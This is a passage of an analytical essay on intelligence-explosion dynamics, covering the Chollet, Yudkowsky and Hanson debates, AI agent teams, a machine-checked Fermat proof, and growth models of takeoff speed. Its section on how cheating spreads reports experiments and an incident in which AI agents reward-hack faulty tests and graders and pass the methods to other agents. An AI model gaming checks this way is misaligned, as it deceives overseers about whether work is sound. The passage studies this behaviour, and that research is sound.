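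François Chollet made a similar case about AI in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky quotes it at length in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Chollet holds that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools, mathematics and institutions. A gifted person ten thousand years ago had no writing and few intellectual challenges, so could not have done what a gifted person does today. He concludes that civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI, and that this AI will be no more able than any individual person to build something greater than itself. On his view, the loop of self-improvement has been running for thousands of years and has produced only linear progress.

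Yudkowsky replies that this would need a general rule that no single system can get much further on a problem than civilisation has. Go is a counterexample. AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, surpassed the knowledge people had accumulated over many generations after three days of playing against itself. But AI research lacks Go's fixed rules and quick results, so a single system may not surpass accumulated human knowledge there.

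His other example is a chess game that Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, won against thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum with the help of four chess masters. Yudkowsky concludes that human brains combine inefficiently, probably because speech carries so little information between them. The game shows that a thousand brains are not a thousand times as good as one. But coordination still helps if the crowd plays better than its typical member would, even if it loses to Kasparov. Kasparov had also learned from generations of other players, so the game tested how well many minds coordinate at one time, not how much they gain by building on each other's knowledge over time.

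The two also disagree about the historical record. Chollet says that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. In its reply, MIRI largely grants that recent scientific progress has been linear, but blames human bureaucracy for this and points out that world economic output has grown exponentially. Neither scientific progress nor economic output directly measures problem-solving ability, so the choice of scale affects the answer, as it does in chess.

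Chollet's weakest step is to infer that because civilisation was needed to produce the first capable AI, it will be needed just as much for later advances. A system trained on civilisation's books, code and scientific papers starts with much of that inheritance, so it may need far less help to take the next step. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, while physical experiments ran no faster, progress might speed up about fiftyfold. Even if his figure is wrong, any large speed-up would contradict Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI.

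### Hanson and Yudkowsky on Engelbart

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. On Overcoming Bias, the blog that hosted much of the debate, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that would use its tools to improve its tools until it could "take over the world". He thought Engelbart's team was the closest real case. The skilled team had understood a powerful new technology earlier than almost anyone and worked for years on tools that improved each other. Hanson asked what odds of a takeover would have been reasonable even for such a favourable case.

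In *Engelbart*, Yudkowsky explained the result differently. Engelbart's tools sped up typing and editing, but people still had to do the creative thinking. If handling text is only a tenth as large a part of intellectual work as Engelbart supposed, a hoped-for 20 percent gain shrinks to 2 percent. A compiler, which turns source code into a form a computer can run, has the same limitation. It can make itself 50 percent faster by compiling its own code, but a faster compiler doesn't find better optimisations, so the gain comes only once.

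The team also depended on progress elsewhere. If a group creates 1 percent of the progress it uses, a 50 percent improvement in its own work produces an overall gain of half a percent. To use Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile, suppose each gain would lead to another 1.5 times as large if the group did all the relevant work itself. If it did only half, the multiplier would fall to 0.75 and the process would die away. The group would have to do more than two-thirds of the work for its gains to keep growing.

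Hanson thinks groups will rarely be that self-sufficient. His *Dreams of Autarky* (1999) argues that futurists habitually picture colonies, factories and AI systems as independent because people underestimate how much they rely on trade. An isolated group may become more capable over time, but groups that trade do too, and they stay ahead because they can specialise. Gains should therefore spread through trade and copying. Software might become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone builds a single program that can pass for human.

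Yudkowsky accepted that computing had developed this way, but he expected AI to be different because it could take over the research as well as the tools. In one scenario, a team one day ahead of its rivals has emulated human researchers that run ten thousand times faster than people. Each hour gives these researchers more than a year to work on speeding themselves up further, so a lead that would be trivial between human teams could become decisive. Hanson found this pace the hardest part to believe, since nothing in earlier growth suggested that a system's ability could double within hours. He and Yudkowsky agreed that much depended on whether such growth would outpace rivals' ability to catch up.

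Events since 2008 have favoured parts of each position. Yudkowsky remarked that ordinary computers did their own hard calculations instead of sending them to distant specialised processors, but people now send them away whenever they use a chatbot that runs in a data centre. He also expected AIs with different designs to have difficulty sharing improvements, but today's language models can all read the same text and code. AI laboratories also still buy chips from other companies that depend on suppliers around the world. On the other hand, AI systems now do some of the thinking that Engelbart's tools left to people. One laboratory might therefore be able to run the whole loop of improving algorithms while depending on the rest of the world for chips.

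Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about Cyc, a project led by Lenat to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Hanson thought AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. If so, progress would come from building up and sharing a large stock of knowledge, and no single insight would give one team a huge lead. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless because its entries were labels without understanding. Both seem to have been partly right, since language models depend on text written by millions of people but acquire their knowledge through a general learning method rather than hand-written entries.

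### Copies as a collective

Much of the argument for collective effort loses its force when applied to AI, because thousands of copies of a system in one data centre already form a collective. In its reply to Chollet, MIRI argues that if a group of agents pursues its goals coherently, outsiders will see the same results whether they call it a hundred minds or one.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that human groups outperform individuals mainly because their members work in parallel and specialise in different things. Copies of an AI can clearly work in parallel. A company could run about twenty times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips away from other tasks, or within weeks by installing more chips. Training twenty times as many human researchers would take years.

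Copies can also communicate more easily than people can. Yudkowsky mentions that 43 people at Microsoft had a say in the shutdown menu of Windows Vista, and that more than a year of discussion produced a few hundred lines of unimpressive code. A group of 43 has 903 possible pairs, which makes it hard for everyone to keep everyone else informed. Human organisations deal with this by adding layers of management. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI chief executive could talk to every employee directly, so an organisation of AIs might need far fewer layers.

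It is less clear that copies can replace a variety of viewpoints. Suppose 101 agents each have a 60 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is right only 60 percent of the time, no better than a single agent. Real copies fall in between, because different instructions and random choices lead them to different answers. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of copies can gain this way.

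### Genetic, memetic and cooperative improvement

Genewein and colleagues divide recursive self-improvement into three kinds, each modelled on a way in which human abilities have grown.

Genetic improvement changes the design of a system, meaning the genes of a person or the code, training methods and chip designs of an AI. Human genes change slowly, but an AI can edit its own code at any time, so this kind of improvement may matter much more for machines than it has for people over the last few hundred thousand years.

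Memetic improvement adds to what a system can draw on, without changing the system's design. The additions can be proofs, software, notes, examples or anything else that saves effort later. An AI that spends a day finding a proof can store it, and other systems can then look it up or learn from it in training. AlphaZero improved this way by training on its own games while its design stayed fixed.

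Cooperative improvement comes from dividing work. Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he'd had to grow his own food, however many physics books he owned. Specialisation frees resources, and a group that reinvests them can support more members and finer specialisation. Genewein and colleagues distinguish this from merely adding agents, which makes a group larger but not more efficient. They find that specialisation in current AI teams is often superficial, because the members are usually the same model with different instructions. Most of these teams' gains come from working in parallel.

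Only cooperative improvement needs several minds. A single system can change its own design (genetic improvement) and store and reuse what it has learned (memetic improvement). If most future gains come from these two, human progress through larger and more specialised societies may be a poor guide to AI.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, give cooperation a much larger role. They argue that each earlier leap in intelligence created a new kind of social unit rather than simply upgrading individual brains. Language let people build on knowledge that none of them could have recreated alone. Writing and bureaucracy then stored some of that intelligence in institutions, so a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the whole economy. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from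 billions of people working with even more AI agents, and to grow the way a city does.

They also find something like a society inside individual models. When the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B work through a problem, they produce exchanges that question and check it from different viewpoints. Developers had not trained them to do this, and the tendency grew when models were rewarded only for correct answers. Encouraging these exchanges improved the models' accuracy.

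This finding weakens the case for many minds as much as it supports it. If one model can produce a useful debate, then good reasoning may need several viewpoints but not several separate agents. The history is also less one-sided than Evans and colleagues suggest. They cite evidence that primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups, but the usual version of that theory says that larger groups favoured larger brains, which improve individuals. And even if every past leap in intelligence was social, that doesn't rule out other ways of increasing it.

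### When teams of agents beat single ones

In experiments, coordination helps AI agents with some tasks and hurts with others. Yubin Kim and colleagues, in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. On financial analysis, where agents can examine different figures separately, teams with a central coordinator scored about 81 percent higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on the previous one, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent. Teams also tended to have no advantage once a single agent could solve about 45 percent of the tasks.

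Part of a team's advantage comes from using more computation. In 2025, engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a lead agent with several helpers scored 90 percent higher than a single agent on an internal research test. But such teams used about four times as many tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces. On a related web-browsing test, the number of tokens explained about 80 percent of the variation in scores. A fair test of coordination would give the single agent the same number of tokens as the team. On tasks where it could use them as well as the team, the team's main advantage would be finishing sooner.

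### Fermat's Last Theorem

The most impressive teams of AI agents so far have worked on mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, but a computer can check a proof only if someone writes out every step in a formal language. Human mathematicians had been working on such a version since 2024 and expected it to take years. Dozens of Claude agents finished in 11 days, proving about 30,000 intermediate theorems in the formal language Lean.

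The agents' first attempts failed. They made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform developed by researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) and their collaborators. Prove2Me keeps a shared map of the theorems and how they depend on each other, so an agent can see what remains to be proved and choose a suitable theorem to work on. It also describes each theorem in ordinary language, which helps agents find and reuse earlier results.

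The agents produced about six billion tokens, which would have taken a single agent almost two years at a hundred tokens a second. The size of the team therefore explains much of the speed, but the failed attempts show that a large team also needed a good way to coordinate. Anthropic also reports a smaller project, run on three ordinary subscriptions, in which agents sharing work through Prove2Me took three days to formalise a theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

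Some human proofs have also taken large collaborations. One example is the classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, describe it as the work of mathematicians from several countries and generations between the 1950s and the 1980s, who relied partly on trust and consensus. The Fermat agents could instead use Lean to check each other's results.

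The Fermat project shows that a team of AIs inside one company can carry out a huge coordinated task with little human help. The only mathematical guidance people gave was occasional short instructions about which part to do next. But people had already found the proof, and the agents had to make it precise enough for a computer to check. The project is therefore weaker evidence about whether AI teams can do without people on problems that nobody knows how to solve.

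### How cheating spreads

A shared record can spread mistakes as easily as discoveries. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how agents learn reward hacking, or earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, from their teammates. Across 17 experiments, Vaid gave about 20,000 agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. Agents could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but their instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test.

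In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence that told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents who later saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

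Although an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents both permission to cheat and a working method, and that rejection removes only the permission.

Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated in every round. The share of other agents who cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds, though none of the work was labelled as accepted. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share stayed at 12 percent.

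The effect depended strongly on the model and the situation. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. When agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 of them followed the rule. But in another experiment, 70 percent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those who had not. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task had a faulty test that honest code could not pass, so the percentages don't show how often teams cheat in ordinary work.

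Something similar has happened without a planted cheat. The technology site tbreak reports that a swarm of AI agents at Google DeepMind had solved 37 problems honestly when one agent found a way to get fake proofs past the automatic grader. The method spread through a shared library, and the swarm cleared the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24 percent of the agents objected by auditing the fakes, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

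The Fermat team shared its work just as freely, but Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid, and a separate program confirmed that the final theorem was the right one. Sharing spreads mostly sound results when the check is this reliable, but if the check has a flaw, the first agent to find it can tell all the others. A team improving AI systems would usually rely on benchmarks and training runs, which are much easier to game than a proof checker.

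### What each claim implies for takeoff speed

If enhancement needs many minds but they can be copies, this would hardly slow takeoff. A laboratory with an AI that is a capable researcher could run thousands of copies within days if it had enough chips. The speed of takeoff would then depend on how many copies the laboratory could run and how much of their work repeated what others had already done.

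A need for coordination could either slow takeoff or make it more sudden. Agents that lose track of a project or copy each other's cheats waste computing power, and someone has to audit their results. But better organisation can produce a large gain without improving the underlying model. Prove2Me, for example, turned a failing project into one that finished in 11 days. If organising AI teams well is the main obstacle, progress could be slow for a while and then jump when someone finds a better method, which other laboratories could copy quickly.

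Needing human minds would slow takeoff the most, because people can't be copied or sped up. In the earlier example, 49 generations of 10 percent improvement lead to 100 times human intelligence. If people need 30 days to evaluate each generation and decide what to do next, the process takes at least four years, however fast the AI works. If they need only three days, the minimum is about five months. The speed of takeoff therefore depends less on whether people take part than on how long they take with each generation. The work on Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that this delay can be very short when a computer can check the results.

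If enhancing intelligence requires work across the whole economy, takeoff should be slow, since companies have to build factories, train staff and adopt new tools. But a laboratory may not need the whole economy to improve its algorithms, in which case AI could advance very quickly inside the laboratory while life outside changed much more slowly. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) makes this point, noting that companies must redesign how they work and governments must develop expertise.

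Takeoff could still be fast if the work were spread among many laboratories. Yudkowsky pointed out in his debate with Hanson that AI projects that traded improvements might all take off together. No single project would pull ahead of the others, but people who relied on slower human institutions could still be left behind.

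## How research returns and the length of each improvement cycle determine takeoff speed

Thousands of AI researchers in one data centre could make progress much faster than the people they replaced. Whether that progress keeps accelerating depends on how much each improvement helps them find the next one. Its speed also depends on how long each improvement cycle takes.

### Jones's equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for the growth of technology, and many models of an intelligence explosion now start from it. In Ord's notation, it is

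dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The left side is how much technology improves per year.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers repeating each other's experiments and spending time coordinating. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling progress takes four times as many researchers.

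The positive exponent β represents ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ / A^β. If β is 1, the same researchers achieve half the percentage growth each time technology doubles.

With a fixed number of researchers, technology's growth rate therefore keeps falling. It stays constant only if L^λ grows as fast as A^β, in which case technology grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers. If λ/β is 2 and the number of researchers doubles every twenty years, technology doubles every ten years.

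The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research. When research grows steadily, r is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far.

### When AI does the research

A software intelligence explosion is one driven by better algorithms alone, on a fixed stock of chips. To model it, let A be the efficiency of AI software and let AI do all the research. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A, where C is the computing power available. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

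dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Let p = 1 + λ − β be the new exponent. Growth accelerates if p > 1, which happens exactly when λ > β, or equivalently when r > 1.

The literature uses r for two different quantities. Ord uses it for the exponent called p here, while Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* and Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) use it for the returns to research. The two numbers can differ a lot. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, the returns to research are 1.25 but p is 1.1.

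Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, after which the same chips can run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling requires six papers and the one after that requires 18. The doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down. If the doublings require 2, 3 and 4.5 papers instead, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of AIs grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling.

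Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so two processes with the same r can accelerate at different rates. For example, r is 2 both when λ is 1 and β is 0.5 and when λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, but each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the one before in the first case and 84 percent as long in the second.

Progress can also be very fast when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson expect that a company whose AI can do all AI research could soon run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. In Jones's equation, a thousandfold increase in L makes progress 32 times faster if λ is 0.5, whatever the value of β. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling after that increase takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software becomes 32 times as efficient within ten months. If r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days, efficiency doubles about thirty times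 in a year, a gain of about a billionfold, even though each doubling takes longer than the last.

These figures don't account for duplicated work or added chips. If computing power keeps growing steadily and r is below 1, efficiency eventually grows r/(1 − r) times as fast as computing power. With an r of 0.7 and computing power that doubles every year, efficiency ends up doubling about every five months.

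Ord points out that this is a model of efficiency rather than intelligence, since A measures how many researchers the chips can run, not how good they are. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But if λ is low, a thousand copies would achieve little more than one.

### Three growth curves

Suppose A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 1 per year, so that dA/dt = A^p. The roboticist Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, gives the exact solution for exponents above 1. If p = 1 + 1/n, then

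A = (n/(n − t))^n

For p = 1.1, n is 10, so A is (10/5)^10, or 1,024, after five years and infinite after ten. For p = 1, growth is exponential and A is e^5, or about 148, after five years. For p = 0.8, A is (1 + t/5)^5, which is 32 after five years.

| | p = 1.1 | p = 1 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| After 5 years | 1,024 | 148 | 32 |
| After 9 years | 10 billion | 8,103 | 172 |
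| Time to reach a million | 7.5 years | 13.8 years | 74 years |

A grows without limit on all of these curves, even the one with p = 0.8, though there it takes 74 years to reach a million.

The curves are also hard to tell apart at first. After a year, the fastest is about 15 percent ahead of the slowest, which is well within the error of most measurements of AI progress. Researchers' estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, so they don't show which curve applies.

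In this equation, any exponent above 1 produces an infinity, though with an exponent of 1.01 it takes a hundred years. Moravec was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough. Exponential growth needs an exponent of exactly 1, which seems unlikely to happen by chance. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might nevertheless keep AI progress close to exponential by adding restrictions when it seemed too fast and removing them when it seemed too slow. They compare this to governments tightening and relaxing COVID rules.

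These examples assume that AI does all the research from the start. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, also modeled people and computers working together. People add to the world's knowledge at a steady rate, computers add to it in proportion to their speed, V, and each unit of knowledge multiplies V by a fixed factor. This gives dV/dt = V(1 + V), which has the same form as the equation behind Bostrom's 18-month figure.

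The growth looks ordinary for a long time. Suppose computers would double in speed every two years if people did all the research. Computers that contribute to the research are less than 1 percent faster than that trend fourteen years before the singularity, about 55 percent faster three years before, and more than ten times faster three and a half months before.

Moravec doubted that knowledge would multiply speed in this way, since new discoveries often replace old ones or weaken their effect. But he found that the model still produces a singularity under the much weaker assumption that speed is proportional to the square of knowledge, for instance because knowledge increases both the power of each computer and the number of computers. If speed is proportional to knowledge itself, growth is only exponential.

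### Acceleration without infinity

Super-exponential growth is growth that eventually overtakes every exponential. In the equation dA/dt = A^p, all super-exponential growth is singular, meaning it reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation, and that under other rules of the form dA/dt = f(A), growth can be super-exponential forever without reaching infinity.

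To find out whether it does, add up the time that each small gain takes. A gain of dA takes dA/f(A), so the time to go from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this total is finite and f(A) stays positive, growth is singular. For f(A) = A^1.1 and A starting at 1, the total is ten years, as before.

For f(A) = A log A, the total time is infinite, even though the growth rate, log A, keeps rising. Moravec solved a similar equation, dA/dt = A(1 + log A), which starts at the same level and speed as the three curves above. Its solution is e^(e^t − 1), an exponential inside an exponential. A is about 5.6 after one year, 595 after two and 200 million after three. By year five it has 65 digits, while the curve with p = 1.1 has only reached 1,024. Even so, Moravec's curve never becomes infinite, while the p = 1.1 curve does at year ten.

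A rule of this kind might apply if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes more productive as the others share their results. If output per researcher is proportional to log A, total output is proportional to A log A. According to Ord, the futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured this form for the same reason, and because infinite knowledge in a finite world made no sense to him. Ord thinks it fits only a narrow range of cases, since slightly more duplicated work or difficulty in finding ideas would make growth slower than this form predicts.

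Researchers can't establish whether growth is singular by measuring returns over a limited period, because the total time depends on f(A) at every level, including levels far above any that AI has reached. An r above 1 today is evidence for an explosion, but r could fall later, and an r below 1 could rise.

### Improvement in steps

AI improves in steps rather than continuously, because a laboratory uses one model to help develop the next, and the new model can't contribute until it has been built. Ord compares this to a microphone thirty metres from a loudspeaker. The feedback makes the sound louder about every tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone. Those steps are short enough to ignore, but the steps in AI development can last months or years.

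If dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, continuous growth reaches infinity after one year. If growth instead happens in steps that each take a year and add A² to A, then A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over five years. This is extremely fast, but A is still finite at any given date, because each step adds a finite amount and only a finite number of steps can take place by then.

The generation time, T, is the length of one step. Singular growth is impossible if T never falls below some positive minimum, however large the gains are. It becomes possible if T can fall towards zero, and Ord proves a theorem that gives the exact conditions.

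**Theorem.** Ability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains in ability from successive steps add up to infinity.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations are complete by any date, and each adds a finite amount, so ability is still finite. If the gains have a finite total, ability never exceeds its starting level plus that total. But if the generation times have a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many generations are complete by a finite date, and ability passes every finite level before then.

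Infinitely many improvement cycles can fit into a finite time only if the cycles shorten fast enough. Cycles of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to two years, but cycles of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have an infinite total, even though each is shorter than the last.

A process can become singular, reaching infinity in a finite time, even if the gain from each step is small. Ord compares two processes on either side of this threshold. In the first, the nth step takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth step takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. If A starts at 1 in the first process, it has 620 digits after four steps, or about two years, but the process never becomes singular. If A starts at zero in the second, it takes more than nine years to pass 10, then becomes infinite after about a hundred years.

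We can therefore infer little about the speed of takeoff from whether growth is singular. The process with 620 digits has no singularity, but that is no reason to feel safer about it. Ord adds that even a constant speed-up of AI research, with no further acceleration, could be dangerously fast.

Generation time also differs from doubling time, which depends on both the length of a step and the size of its gain. In the example with yearly steps, A doubles in the first year, but its average doubling time falls to 7.6 months in the second and 1.1 months by the fifth. Every step still takes a year, but someone who extrapolated the doubling times might expect them to reach zero soon.

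### A series of doublings

Before Moravec, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff had worked out how computers might speed up their own development. In 1985, the cost of computing was halving about every four years. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that this rate was proportional to the size of the computer science community, including AI, so costs would halve every two years once AI had doubled its size.

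How soon this model reaches infinity depends on how much people spend. If the annual budget is enough, at the starting price, to buy AI with the capacity of the whole human community, the model reaches infinity in less than five years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes a little over 21. Cutting the budget to one percent lengthens the process less than fivefold because falling computer prices make up for most of the missing money.

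Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but thought a hundredfold increase within 11 years very likely.

Ord uses a simpler version in which successive doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, for a total of four years. Each doubling takes half as long as the last because AI does the research and works twice as fast on the new computers.

Now suppose no doubling can take less than 3 months, perhaps because engineers need that long to make and install new chips. The first four doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, as before, and each later one also takes 3 months.

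| Speed relative to the start | A doubling every two years | Each doubling takes half as long | The same, with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 16 | 8 years | 3.75 years | 3.75 years |
| 32 | 10 years | 3.875 years | 4 years |
| 1,024 | 20 years | 1.4 days short of 4 years | 5.25 years |
| About a million | 40 years | 2 minutes short of 4 years | 7.75 years |

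Without the minimum, the twentieth doubling would take two minutes. No factory could produce a new generation of chips that quickly, so the model must fail well before then.

The minimum cycle length keeps growth from becoming infinite in a finite time, but growth is still very fast, at four doublings a year. Reaching a million takes 21 years with a minimum of one year, and just over five years with a minimum of one month.

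This model leaves out the difficulty of finding new ideas. Ord notes that chip progress has needed more and more labour and money, so doubling researchers' speed would probably not halve the time to the next doubling.

### Generations of people, models and chips

People have the longest generation time. In embryo selection, parents who use in vitro fertilisation choose among several embryos by their genes. In a study presented in MIRI's *New Paper*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom expected selection for intelligence to have significant but not drastic effects over fifty years, and large effects if people continued it for several generations.

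*Embryo Selection For Intelligence* extends an earlier analysis and estimates that choosing the best of ten embryos would add at most about 9 IQ points. The gain is limited because measurable genetic differences explain only about a third of the variation in intelligence scores, and embryos from the same parents share much of their DNA. Each additional embryo also helps less than the one before, so by the same calculation, choosing the best of a hundred would add only about 15 points.

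The children then need about 25 years to grow up and become researchers. If they find a better selection method, its results take another 25 years to arrive.

Iterated embryo selection could make the gains much larger. Scientists would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos and select again. Several generations of selection could take place in a fraction of the time a child takes to grow up. According to the EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection* entry, this might raise heritable traits by several standard deviations. The main technical obstacle is making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that the first baby conceived with such eggs or sperm would be born by 2033.

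But this speeds up only the selection, not the loop that matters for an intelligence explosion. Ten rounds of selection might take only a few years, yet nobody born as a result could contribute to the research until adulthood, so each cycle of Good's loop would still take more than twenty years.

AI models have much shorter generations. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note by Tom Davidson, estimated that training a leading model took about three months, while a company's major releases were one to two years apart. Most of each generation was therefore spent on research. If a generation lasts 15 months and AI cuts the 12 months of research to almost nothing, progress becomes about five times faster. Its pace then depends on the length of the training run.

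Developers can also shorten training by giving up some improvement in the model. An algorithm that makes training twice as efficient can produce either a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. Davidson's central estimate was that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Halving the training time as well requires a sixth doubling. This lowers the growth exponent p from 1.2 to about 1.17, but progress still accelerates.

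The delay is longer if AI takes over the research suddenly, before developers have shortened their training runs. Davidson modelled this with simple spreadsheets, in which training continues throughout instead of restarting for each AI model. The table shows how many months the spreadsheet models take to reach infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
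|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

A year's delay matters to anyone trying to respond to a takeoff, but it doesn't turn a fast takeoff into one that lasts decades.

These models reach infinity because they set no limit on how effective training can become. Eth and Davidson consider a series of training runs, each taking a fixed fraction of the time of the one before. If the first run takes two months and each later run is 10 percent shorter than the last, infinitely many runs take 20 months in total. If each is 25 percent shorter, the total is eight months.

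Ord expects training times to reach a minimum instead. If that minimum is a week, runs that start at two months and shrink by 10 percent each time reach it after about 21 runs and 18 months. From then on, a laboratory can complete 52 runs a year, which is fast but does not produce a singularity.

Chips take longer to improve than software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill) separates the feedback loop in software from those in chip technology and chip production. A better chip design for an existing factory can arrive fairly quickly, but a new factory takes years to build. Ord estimates that it would take decades to develop a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method used to print the smallest features on advanced chips. AI could speed up the design work and perhaps the construction, but it would still have to wait for physical tests and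 machinery.

Suppose a hundredfold improvement takes either 49 cycles that each raise ability by 10 percent or seven cycles that each double it. The generation times below are rough values for comparison.

| Loop | One turn | 49 turns | 7 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | 3 months | 12 years | 21 months |
| Developing and releasing a model, at the pace of early 2025 | 15 months | 61 years | 9 years |
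| Building a chip factory | 3 years | 147 years | 21 years |
| Selecting embryos and raising researchers | 25 years | 1,225 years | 175 years |

A large gain per improvement cycle can make up for a long cycle. For example, a chip factory that doubles output every three years contributes more than a training method that adds 1 percent every three months.

Some loops are much shorter than any in the table. An AI agent can rewrite its own instructions and tools in seconds. But if the underlying model stays the same, Ord expects the agent to run out of useful changes quickly. A laboratory might therefore see rapid progress for a few days after each new model, then wait a long time for the next one.

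The length of these loops could matter as much as the returns to research, so Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times. Generation times are also easier to measure than intelligence, because a laboratory knows when each training run began and ended.

### Ord's phases

Ord combines falling generation times with a minimum and a ceiling, and describes an intelligence explosion in four phases.

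In phase 0, AI contributes little, so people do the research and ability grows exponentially at a human pace. In phase 1, AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential. In phase 2, the generation time can't fall much further, so growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than in phase 0. In phase 3, ability approaches a ceiling and growth slows to a stop.

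The series of doublings with a three-month minimum illustrates the middle two phases. Computers become 16 times faster over the 3.75 years of Phase 1, then 16 times faster every year in Phase 2 until they approach a ceiling. Most of the improvement therefore comes after acceleration has ended, so the danger has not necessarily passed when the growth rate stops rising.

This sequence assumes that each turn multiplies ability by about the same factor. If each turn adds a fixed amount instead, growth in phase 2 is linear. If the percentage gains keep growing, growth remains super-exponential even after generation times have stopped falling. Phase 3 could also come early. Ord mentions that a system's improvement might slow long before it nears the best possible design, because the system becomes too large or complicated to improve easily.

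### How high and how fast

The height of the ceiling and the speed of growth can vary independently. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* assumes that, once AI can do all AI research, software efficiency can still rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or about 20 to 53 doublings. But the nearest ceiling could be much lower, for instance if the training data lacks something important.

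The fast-growth examples in the table use an r of 3, with no duplicated work and a first doubling that takes 30 days. Each later doubling takes 63 percent as long as the one before, down to a minimum of five days.

| | Fast growth | Slow growth |
|---|---|---|
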